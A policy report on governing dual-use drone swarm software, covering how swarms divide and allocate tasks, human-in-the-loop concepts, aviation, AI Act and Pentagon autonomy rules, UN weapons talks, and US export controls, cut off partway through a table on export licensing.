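# Governing dual-use drone swarms: mission assignment, data collection, route changes and approval of escalation

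## What swarm control software does, and why soldiers and civilians use the same programs

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another under the direction of a person, the operator, who directs them as a group and answers their requests. Swarm control software does work that would otherwise need a pilot for every drone. It keeps the drones flying and out of each other's way, divides a job among them, and shows the operator what they have found. A fire service can use it to look for people cut off by a wildfire, a police force to patrol a city, and an army to find targets.

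Most of the program is the same in all three cases. This software is dual-use, meaning it has both civil and military uses, so a buyer or regulator can learn little from the product's name about what a given swarm will do. The swarm's behavior depends on the limits someone has set and where in the software those limits are.

### Many drones and one swarm

*Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, defines a swarm as at least three drones, and up to thousands, that carry out a mission cooperatively with limited need for human attention. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) write in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, that a large fleet is a swarm only if its units coordinate their actions among themselves and respond to a changing environment.

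Ukraine's best-known drone attack did not use a swarm in this sense. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, the country's security service launched small explosive drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and flew them into strategic bombers. President Zelenskyy said the operation used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Zelenskyy on Ukrainian operation targeting aircraft in Russia* (2025). Drones that each have their own pilot are not a swarm, however well the pilots time their attacks. But the term is used loosely, and RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a London defence institute, calls the same operation "swarm-like".

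Drone light shows are harder to classify. One operator may launch hundreds of drones, but each follows a path fixed in advance and does not react to what it meets. GAO counts these shows as swarms, while the stricter definition excludes them. The stricter definition is more useful for setting limits because it separates scripted flights, which an inspector can check line by line before take-off, from flights in which drones reassign their own tasks in the air, which nobody can check that way.

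RUSI prefers the phrase "single operator, multi-platform" for present technology, and reports that such groups have appeared in live-fire trials but not at any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. The number of drones one operator can control has nevertheless risen. A 2007 study predicted that one controller could reliably handle no more than five vehicles, but researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School ran 50 from one ground station in 2015, and RUSI puts the figure today at 100. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, reprinted from The Economist of March 2026, reports that the Ukrainian firm Swarmer has run tests with up to 25 drones, and that its software has already let one operator direct a scout and two bombers in combat. Some Ukrainian analysts quoted there think mature swarms of several dozen are still two or three years off, mainly because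 it is hard to enlarge the radio networks drones use to share data. Buying a system of twenty camera drones for one operator in 2026 is therefore ambitious but plausible.

### One mission, from goal to report

Suppose a fire service owns 20 camera quadcopters, small helicopters with four rotors. Each cruises at 12 metres per second for up to 40 minutes, so it can fly at most 28.8 kilometres on a charge. If its camera covers a strip 50 metres wide, one drone can sweep about 1.4 square kilometres and all 20 can sweep nearly 29, though flying to and from the search area reduces this. The maker offers the same software to the police and to an army reconnaissance unit.

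*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, divides the software into two layers. Platform autonomy is the software on each drone that flies, navigates and recognises objects without a pilot. Above it, orchestration software merges the incoming data into one picture, keeps the drones' flight paths apart, assigns tasks and tracks each drone's position. The two layers are at different stages of development. CSIS finds that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine, but that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can be given only a goal and do everything else itself.

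A search runs through both layers in six steps.

1. **Goal.** The operator draws a boundary around a burnt valley and issues a mission order, the instruction that gives the swarm its goal, area, time and limits: find people, inside this line, within 35 minutes.
2. **Division.** The orchestration software cuts the valley into strips and turns each strip into a task.
3. **Allocation.** It matches tasks to drones, taking account of where each one is and how much battery it has left.
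4. **Flight.** Platform autonomy takes over. Each drone plots a path to its strip, holds its height, and steers around trees and other drones.
5. **Sensing.** A recognition program on the drone compares each camera frame with the kinds of object it has learned to detect. When it finds a match it produces a label, a confidence score and a position.
6. **Report.** The orchestration software combines the detections, so that a person whom two drones have filmed appears once on the map, and puts them in front of the operator.

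In practice the steps form a loop. A faint match in step 5 may lead the software to create a task that no human ordered, such as sending a second drone for a closer look. The ability to create such tasks is often the main reason to use a swarm, but these tasks can also cause a search to drift from its mission order.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe the same chain in military terms. *Command* is the order a human gives, *control* is the arrangement that distributes tasks within the swarm, and *coordination* is how the drones carry out those tasks together. Orders may go to one central computer, to several "squad leaders" or to every drone at once. This choice affects both speed and record keeping. A central computer holds the full record of which drone got which task and why, while in a swarm without a leader that record is spread across twenty drones, and part of it may be lost if some don't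 return.

### Sharing out tasks by auction

An auction is one common way to allocate tasks. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli list it among the ways robots can reach a joint decision by communicating. Suppose the ridge road, the campsite and the quarry each need to be photographed, and three drones are free. Each drone's computer calculates how many seconds the drone would need to reach each place and sends those times as its bids, so the lowest bid is the best.

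| | Ridge road | Campsite | Quarry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 40 s | 60 s | 120 s |
| Drone B | 50 s | 110 s | 130 s |
| Drone C | 90 s | 100 s | 70 s |

Under the simplest rule, the software accepts the lowest bid in the table, removes that drone and task, and repeats. Drone A gets the ridge road at 40 seconds. The lowest remaining bid is drone C's 70 seconds for the quarry. That leaves drone B with the campsite, where the campers wait 110 seconds. The flight times total 220 seconds.

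Three drones can be paired with three tasks in six ways, and a program that compares all six does better. It sends drone B to the ridge road (50 seconds), drone A to the campsite (60) and drone C to the quarry (70). Because drone A does not take its nearest task, the total falls to 180 seconds and every place has a drone overhead within 70 seconds. Twenty drones and twenty tasks can be paired in about 2.4 billion billion ways, so practical programs use either a method that finds the best total without listing every pairing or a quick auction that produces a slightly worse total.

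If drone C fails on the way, the quarry goes back on the list and the other drones bid again. Military software works much the same way. The Straits Times article describes Nemyx, a product of the American firm Auterion, in which a drone automatically takes over another drone's target if that drone drops out.

The auction uses the same arithmetic whether the object at the quarry is a stranded family or a howitzer. It also doesn't filter out tasks that the mission order forbids. If a forbidden task is on the list, some drone will win it, so whoever sets the limits has to keep such tasks off the list or make the software reject every bid for them.

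### What the fire service and the army share

Military and civilian swarms share much of their software because navigation, collision avoidance, dividing an area into search strips and recognising objects in a picture are the same engineering problems over a burnt valley and over a front line. Bailey, a Canadian officer, writes in the 2025 thesis *Killer Robots Beyond the Loop* that the technology that plans a delivery van's route also guides patrols in contested airspace, and the technology that identifies traffic signs also identifies military targets. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli list search and rescue as a possible swarm use alongside surveillance and attacks on air defences. In *The Autonomy Stack*, a 2026 trade article in Inside Unmanned Systems, a vendor's sales director describes the next stage of drone software as understanding a goal, and gives finding "a bad guy" and inspecting a solar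 panel as examples of this ability.

What differs between the three customers is mostly settings, training data and law.

| | Fire service | Police | Army reconnaissance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object the software looks for | People, hot spots | A person or car matching a description | Vehicles, guns, trenches |
| Payload | Camera | Camera | Camera |
| Who may give orders | Incident commander | Authorised officer | Unit commander |
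| Who receives the report | Rescue crews | Patrols, investigators | Headquarters, perhaps artillery |
| Main body of rules | Aviation and privacy law | The same, plus law on police powers | Law of armed conflict |

Payload does not always distinguish a military drone from a civil one. A military drone is often a civil drone with a bomb on it, but a reconnaissance drone can be identical to one used by the fire service and still supply the coordinates for an artillery strike. Inspecting the aircraft alone would not reveal this difference in use.

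A recognition program needs example pictures of each new kind of object, so changing what the software looks for takes more than changing a menu setting, though perhaps not much more. Reports on Operation Spider's Web suggest that Ukraine trained such a program on old Soviet bombers in its own museums. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* says the program probably helped the pilots aim, but finds no public confirmation that any drone struck on its own.

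### Three programs that crossed the line

The same operation is the best-documented case of hobby software in a major attack. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that the drones ran ArduPilot, a free autopilot program whose code anyone may copy and change, as did Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) and CSIS. It's FOSS's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia* traces ArduPilot to an amateur community that Chris Anderson, one of the program's founders, started in 2007 after building a prototype from a Lego kit. In the attack, people steered the drones remotely while the autopilot kept them stable between commands, so the operation used platform autonomy with almost no orchestration.

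Accounts of the damage differ widely. The Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis* claims 41 aircraft. American officials quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) estimated that up to 20 were hit, about ten of which were destroyed. Even the lower count is high for a program that hobbyists wrote for model aircraft. Ukraine did not have to buy the program, so no seller could have refused to supply it.

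Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, is an upper-layer program with a similar history. CSIS traces it to 2016, when volunteers made a digital map to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. As wartime needs grew, Delta gained functions for keeping drones out of each other's way, telling friend from foe, showing live video with AI analysis, and sending secure messages. It now takes in data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot, and it connects a force that flies around 400 types of drone. Most of those drones still have their own crews, so Delta is orchestration software that mostly coordinates individual drones rather than swarms. CSIS counts three to six people behind a single strike by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera. A shared map of moving units with a list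 of jobs is also roughly what a fire service's control room needs.

The US Air Force has gone furthest in making the separation of software from aircraft official. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jet drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, and it buys the aircraft and their "mission autonomy" under separate contracts. The US Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes this as "software sold separately". Six vendors share the software contracts, according to the US Air Force announcement of June 2026. A common interface standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, makes the arrangement possible. On 24 February 2026, an aircraft built by the American firm Anduril flew part of a test under software from a competitor, Shield AI, then switched to Anduril's own software without landing, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril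 CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reported.

The Air Force divides the software a little differently from CSIS, into mission autonomy and flight autonomy. An officer quoted in the magazine calls mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat," while flight autonomy handles basic operation and safety. Both can run on the same aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, the service keeps them separate so that engineers can update mission software quickly without affecting airworthiness.

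Replacing a swarm's mission program may take minutes and removes any limits on the swarm written into that program, but limits written into the flight software stay in force.

Skydio, an American manufacturer quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems, by contrast designs its drone, docking station and software as one system. This makes it harder for customers to replace the control software and leaves them more dependent on the manufacturer to decide what the drone may do. The market as a whole seems to be moving the other way. In the same article, the head of VOTIX, which sells orchestration software for civil drones, argues that industry needs a standard that mirrors the Air Force's.

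### In, on and out of the loop

People who argue about such systems usually describe the human's part with three phrases. Bailey gives definitions taken from the legal scholar Benjamin Perrin, all of them about weapons:

- With a human **in the loop**, the system can select targets and apply force only after a human authorises it.
- With a human **on the loop**, it can do both without authorisation, but a human supervises and can step in to override it.
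- With a human **out of the loop**, it does both without authorisation, supervision or intervention.

Bailey notes that these terms are functional shorthand and that neither American nor Canadian military doctrine supports them. They can also describe unarmed swarms if "apply force" is replaced with the disputed step, such as following a person or filming through a window.

The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" mislead when people apply them to a whole swarm. Two quadcopters flying head-on at 12 metres per second each close at 24, so from 48 metres apart they have two seconds to avoid a collision. No operator can approve twenty drones' evasive turns at that pace, and none should try. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call direct control of each unit in a swarm both impossible and counterproductive; human involvement has to move to the level of the group. The fire service might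 sensibly have its operator out of the loop for collision avoidance, on the loop when the software shifts drones from one strip to another, and in the loop before any drone follows someone who is walking away. A buyer will learn more by asking a vendor which actions have a human in the loop than by asking whether there is one.

### The limits and the audit

The answers are written down and built into the software. Together they form the swarm's governance envelope, which is the set of limits on its missions, data, routes and escalation, along with the audit that checks those limits.

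The limit on missions determines who may give the swarm an order, so that a police officer who borrows the fire service's terminal cannot turn a search for survivors into a search for a suspect. The limit on data determines what the cameras may record over the valley and its back gardens, and how long anyone may keep the recordings. The limit on routes sets how far a drone may stray from its planned path, usually within a geofence, a boundary the software must not let it cross. The limit on escalation determines when the software must stop and get a human's authorisation before taking a step more intrusive or dangerous than the mission order already allows. The audit uses records made during the flight to compare what the drones did with what the order permitted.

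A fire service, a police force and an army unit could buy the same twenty quadcopters and the same control program, but each would need a different envelope of permitted actions. Descending to ten metres over a person lying still is appropriate in a search for wildfire survivors. Over a street demonstration, the same descent may be unlawful surveillance, and near a front line it may be the last step before someone calls in artillery.

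## Establish which rules govern the swarm's use

The fire service, the police and the army unit each need permission from different people before they use the swarm. The rules that apply depend mostly on who is flying the swarm, for what purpose, and what the drones carry. An owner can therefore bring a swarm under a different body of law by lending it to another agency or attaching a different payload, without changing the software.

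The approvals in this table are American, with European ones where they differ.

| Step | Fire service | Police | Army reconnaissance unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly twenty drones out of the pilot's sight | Federal aviation regulator; in Europe, a national authority | The same | Military aviation authorities, plus the civil regulator in shared airspace |
| Let software pick out people or vehicles | The service's own management | The force's own management; in the EU, also a judge or independent authority before live face recognition in public | Unit commander |
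| Act on what the software finds | Incident commander | An officer with the legal power to stop or search | Commander, under the rules of engagement |
| Fit a weapon and let a person choose each target | Illegal unless the aviation regulator authorises it | The same, plus state law | Ordinary weapons-buying process, with a legal review |
| Fit a weapon and let software choose the targets | As above | As above | Three senior Pentagon officials before development, and three again before use |

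### Permission to fly

Civil users must first comply with aviation law. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates small civil drones in the United States under Part 107, which requires a pilot to keep the drone in sight and to fly only one at a time. One operator who sends twenty drones across a burnt valley breaks both rules, so the fire service needs a waiver. In 2025 and 2026 the FAA granted waivers that let one police pilot fly four drones. At that ratio the fire service would need five pilots for its twenty quadcopters, four more than the system's design assumes. A waiver covers only the organisation that applied for it and the kind of flight described in the application, so police who borrow the fire service's drones cannot fly them under its waiver.

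Public agencies can also fly their drones as "public aircraft" under an FAA authorisation when they perform governmental functions, which under federal law include firefighting, search and rescue, and law enforcement. The agency then vouches for its own pilots and the condition of its aircraft. A contractor filming the same valley for an insurance company cannot use this route, even with the same drones.

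The FAA proposed a more permanent arrangement, Part 108, in August 2025. Under the proposal, an organisation would hold a permit or, for larger or riskier work, a certificate. It would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for the fleet and flight coordinators to watch the flights, and neither role would need the pilot certificate required today. A permit for work in the civic interest would allow up to 25 drones in the air at once, which is enough for the fire service. That cap applies to the whole fleet, so it doesn't settle how many drones one coordinator can sensibly supervise. A buyer should check these proposed terms against the regulation in force before planning a fleet around them.

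EU rules sort drone flights by risk. A small drone that stays within its pilot's sight and below 120 metres usually needs no prior approval. A flight beyond the pilot's sight generally falls into the "specific" category, which requires the operator to submit a risk assessment and get an authorisation from the national aviation authority. But the EU's basic aviation regulation excludes aircraft on military, police, firefighting, and search and rescue duty for a public authority, unless a member state chooses to apply the EU rules to them. A fire service may therefore be subject only to national rules when it flies a search, even if a private surveyor would need an authorisation under EU law to make the same flight.

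A drone's payload can change which rules apply, even when the user stays the same. Since 2018, a US statute has prohibited anyone from flying a drone fitted with a dangerous weapon without the FAA's authorisation, with a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. A camera drone that drops a life jacket to a stranded swimmer doesn't fall under that ban, even though its release mechanism may be identical to one that drops a grenade.

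### Rules on the recognition software

The EU's AI Act regulates the software itself, but it too looks to the user's purpose. It does not apply to AI systems that someone sells or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the word "exclusively", and the Act's preamble explains what follows when a system changes hands:

- If the army lends its swarm to the fire service for a week, the Act applies to that week's use, and the fire service must make sure that the system complies.
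- If the maker sells one product to both armies and police forces, the product must comply, even though the army's own use of it stays outside the Act.
- If the army buys a civil swarm and uses it only for reconnaissance, the Act does not cover that use, whether or not the army modifies the software.

Switching from one civil use to another can also add duties. If the police add face recognition to the fire service's person-finder, they give the system a purpose that the Act classes as high-risk, and they take on the duties of its provider, such as risk management and technical documentation. The Act bans law enforcement from using live face recognition in public places except in a few cases, including searches for missing people and for suspects in serious crimes. Privacy law also limits what the cameras may record.

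The United States has no equivalent statute, so the rules depend largely on each agency's internal policy. At the Department of Homeland Security, for example, one AI directive covers both the federal disaster agency and the Border Patrol. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department has revised that directive, 139-08, to let its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the list of prohibited uses. The officer must consult other officials and record the technical and operational reasons. A waiver cannot override law, regulation or government-wide policy.

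The directive still prohibits staff from relying solely on AI output for an arrest, search or seizure. But one official can lift that prohibition, so it protects people less than a statute would, and an agent in the field may not know which kind of rule applies. The revision also changed when human oversight is mandatory. The January 2025 version required it for AI that affects safety or rights, while the new one requires it where the use is "high impact", meaning that the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. As MeriTalk describes the definition, a swarm's label would qualify if agents stopped someone mainly because of it. If they treated the label as one tip among several, they could argue that it did not qualify. An auditor would need to know how much weight the agents gave the label, which is seldom written down.

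### What the Pentagon's directive covers

Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012. It sets conditions for designing, buying and using autonomous weapons rather than banning them. The conditions depend on whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, if they can attack without further input from that person. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, rank those the operator has selected and determine when to fire.

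A specific target group is a discrete set of objects, such as a particular formation of tanks, not a general class or model of tank. If the army fits its quadcopters with explosives, the swarm is semi-autonomous when the operator orders it to hit four howitzers she has picked out on the screen, and autonomous when she orders it to hit any howitzer in the valley. The swarm may run the same program in both cases.

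Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify what level is appropriate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats defended this vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level varies with the weapon's setting. The standard does not require anyone to control the weapon constantly or approve each attack.

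Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The text doesn't require this, and it defines an autonomous weapon system as one that attacks with nobody in the loop. A commander or contractor should therefore work from the text.

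The directive's limits on time and area are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period, a geographic area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator. The directive sets no figures, so the mission order must supply them. Both limits are needed, because a quadcopter that may fly for 20 minutes at 12 metres per second can travel 14.4 kilometres, and a time limit alone lets it attack anywhere in a circle of about 650 square kilometres. Confining it to a box of one kilometre by two reduces that area to two square kilometres.

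Autonomous weapons also need senior review, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check the human judgment standard, the limits on time and area, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the test plans or results, and the legal review. An approved weapon needs another review if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets take it outside the earlier approval. Replacing a swarm's mission software could therefore require a new review, even if the owner can do it in minutes.

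Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, and that fire only at equipment;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer might.

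The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous, and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover the army's camera swarm. The reconnaissance unit can therefore give its software wide freedom to search, follow and report without meeting the directive's standard of human judgment, although other military rules on testing and intelligence still apply.

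Evidence on how well the Pentagon follows its AI policies is limited and not reassuring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey, published in October 2026, of officials on ten AI projects, including weapons and tools for surveillance or planning. On four projects, officials said the requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI. On three, they did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are less binding than Directive 3000.09. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage. Still, the office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, so project teams may struggle to find anyone to answer their questions.

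### An update due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, with a review every year after that. News searches up to early December found no reissued directive, but one may exist. Anyone who relies on the 2023 version should first check the Pentagon's directives website.

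The memorandum leaves the content of the update largely open. It calls for faster adoption of AI, and for AI that respects the chain of command and is reliable, steerable and controllable. NOTUS reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had written to the defense secretary to ask what changes the department was considering, because he was concerned that speed would weaken human judgment. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried about the revision because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he wanted Congress to put the human role into law. The Senate's draft of the annual defense bill would have forbidden planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase taken from the directive and defined in neither document.

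### Should the orchestration software count as a weapon?

The update has revived an argument about what the directive should cover. In its paper distinguishing platform autonomy from orchestration software, CSIS argues that the definition already covers software that assigns targets to many drones, but that officials still picture a drone or a munition when they read it. CSIS would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. One sentence in the paper goes further and would apply the directive to any agent in the military whose actions can lead to killing or destruction.

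A Just Security article recommends keeping the present categories and making them more precise. Its main example is a swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one, or whether the commander's choice of target lapsed when the formation broke up. The article also calls on the Pentagon to decide how to classify AI agents that plan or advise on attacks.

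The army's unarmed swarm is a hard case for both proposals. Suppose its software finds four howitzers in a tree line, labels them and sends their positions to an artillery battery 15 kilometres away. An officer there looks at the video, decides to attack and gives the order to fire.

The 2023 text of the directive does not cover the quadcopters because they are unarmed platforms. One could argue, though not very strongly, that the drones and guns together form a single weapon system. Such a system would fit the directive's description of semi-autonomous weapons because it uses autonomy to find targets. But the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as weapons plus whatever they need to be self-sufficient, and a howitzer can fire without these drones.

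The answer is the same under CSIS's definition as long as the officer makes the decision, because the software selects nothing for attack on its own authority. If the army removes the officer and connects the software to an automated gun, the software becomes an autonomous weapon system, even though no drone carries a weapon. This improves on the 2023 text, which leaves room to argue that the swarm is only a sensor and the gun an ordinary gun. The broader sentence would cover the swarm even with the officer in place. It would also cover a program that routes fuel trucks to the battery, because that program's actions can lead to destruction too. Such a wide scope would either overwhelm the reviewers or lead everyone to treat the directive as a formality.

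Just Security's tighter definition helps at a different point, when the howitzers drive off before the guns fire. The swarm may then find them again one at a time and send new positions, and a clear rule on scattered groups would settle whether the officer must approve each one again. That rule would not bring the swarm itself under the directive. Classifying AI agents, as the article requests, might do so, but the article does not propose a category for them.

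Whether the officer or the software selects the target depends largely on what the officer sees. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. An officer who studies the video and recognises a howitzer has selected a target. If the officer receives only a label, a confidence score and a map position, with ten seconds to respond, the software has made the selection and the officer has agreed to it. Neither proposal distinguishes between these cases, though the risk of shelling a combine harvester by mistake is far greater in the second.

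A better, narrower change would apply the directive's requirements on testing, interfaces and operator training to any software that supplies positions for attack, whether or not the system is armed, and reserve senior review for systems in which no person selects the target. The directive already takes this approach with semi-autonomous weapons, which are exempt from senior review but not from testing.

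### International law and the Geneva talks

The duty to review new weapons does not depend on the Pentagon's definitions. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty therefore covers more than weapons. A state that connects an unarmed swarm to its artillery has arguably adopted a new method of warfare, even if it has owned the drones and the guns for years.

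Article 36 has weak points because states review their own weapons without outside checks and need not publish the results. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The time allowed for such reviews may be shrinking. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone equipment sets a ten-day target for legal reviews of weapons and exempts systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive review. The memo does not cover reconnaissance swarms, but it draws the same distinction between sensors and weapons that leaves the camera swarm outside the directive.

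Talks on a dedicated treaty take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This definition fits the artillery case better than the Pentagon's does, because it plainly covers a camera swarm and an automated gun joined by software with no officer between them.

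The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as their chair told a later meeting recorded by the United Nations. The report includes a characterisation of these weapons and affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. To reach consensus, the group removed references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Russia and the United States were among the states that pressed for changes. The loss of traceability matters most for an audit, because a state could accept the whole text without promising to keep records that show why a weapon selected its target.

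The text also covers only international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), whereas earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. An instrument based on it would not apply to a police force that armed a swarm in peacetime. States already interpret the agreed wording differently. A United Nations transcript records Türkiye's understanding that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control.

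The convention's review conference took up the report in November. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that on 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Under the new mandate, the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) notes that a binding protocol remains an option. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

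Around 100 states backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). In October, 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so a few military powers can block the rest, and those powers are the most likely to field large swarms. Until at least 2028, an army that connects a camera swarm to its guns will operate under the existing law of war and whatever limits its own government has set.

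## Control who receives the software and what they may use it for

Governments and makers can restrict a swarm before anyone issues a mission order by controlling who gets the software and on what conditions. Governments use export licences, while makers put limits in the sales contract and sometimes build locks into the product. All three controls work best when the customer still needs something from the seller, such as an update, a spare part or the program itself.

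### Swarming on the US Munitions List

In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of items on the US Munitions List under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department licenses exports of most other sensitive goods, including civil drones. Commerce's rules generally don't apply to items on the Munitions List, so a seller has to check that list first.

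Category VIII of the list covers aircraft and their equipment. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), paragraph (h)(12) covers drone "flight control systems and vehicle management systems with swarming capability". It defines swarming drones as ones that interact without human input to avoid collisions and fly in formations, and that can adapt in real time to changes in the operational or threat environment or, if armed, coordinate targeting. Paragraph (i) adds directly related technical data, which under ITAR includes software.

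The State Department has amended Category VIII since that edition. Its explanations of the changes, in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) and an August 2026 rule, do not mention swarming, so the wording probably still stands. A seller should confirm it in the current code.

Whether the swarming entry applies depends on what the system can do, so a program written for wildfire searches can fall under it. Unlike some neighbouring entries, such as the one on mission computers, it does not require the equipment to be "specially designed" for military aircraft.

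The fire service's software meets most of the definition. Its drones avoid one another without asking the operator, and they redistribute the work when one fails. They may not "fly in formations", since twenty drones sweeping separate strips may never hold one. The maker could also argue that an operator who approves the major steps supplies human input, though nobody approves the evasive turns. A scripted light show probably falls outside the entry because its drones do not adapt.

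The maker can ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination, a formal ruling on which department's rules apply. It should do so before a foreign customer sees the code, because sharing technical data can require a licence even if no drone leaves the country. Training the customer's staff may also need approval as a "defense service". The ruling could also affect the aircraft, since paragraph (a)(5) covers any drone specially designed to incorporate an item on the list.

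Civil uses alone may not persuade the department to drop a control. In 2025 companies objected that a new entry on large underwater drones covered vessels that oceanographers and the oil and gas industry use. The department accepted that some had civil uses, but it kept the entry because it judged that the vessels gave a critical military or intelligence advantage. It did exempt certain vessels. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that a later rule, effective 19 October 2026, narrows the controls on some underwater drones. Makers of civil swarm software could seek a similar change, perhaps an exemption for short-range aircraft without weapons.

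### The Commerce Department's rules for civil drones

If the Munitions List does not cover the software, Commerce's entry 9A012 applies to the quadcopters. The entry covers civil drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight, and its rules for aircraft that can fly for 40 minutes changed twice in 2026. Until January 2026, such an aircraft needed a licence for every destination except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom if it could fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 km/h. A rule published that month in the Federal Register (2026) removed the requirement for most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among about forty states.

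The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) went much further from 13 August, dropping the wind test and raising the endurance threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours. According to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, drones below that threshold with a range under 300 kilometres can now go to most destinations without a licence, as can the related software. The fire service's quadcopters fly at most 28.8 kilometres, so they are well inside both limits.

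Three details could still bring a licence requirement back:

- **The camera.** Commerce kept national security controls on short-endurance drones that carry certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation sensors. It did not want adversaries to buy a cheap drone and unscrew an expensive sensor. A fire service looking for hot spots is likely to want a thermal camera, so the maker has to check the exact model.
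- **The customer.** Sales to military users, or for military use, can need a licence in a group of countries that includes China. Embargoes and sanctions also continue to apply.
- **A military feature.** If the maker adds even one capability for a military customer that it would not include in a civil product, Commerce wants the aircraft reviewed as possible "military aircraft" under a stricter entry, 9A610. The feature need not be significant.

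The table applies these rules to four sales by an American maker. It assumes that no other sanctions apply.

| Customer and product | If the Munitions List covers the software | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese fire service, ordinary cameras | State Department licence | No licence |
| Portuguese fire service, controlled thermal cameras | State Department licence | Commerce licence, or an exception for close allies |
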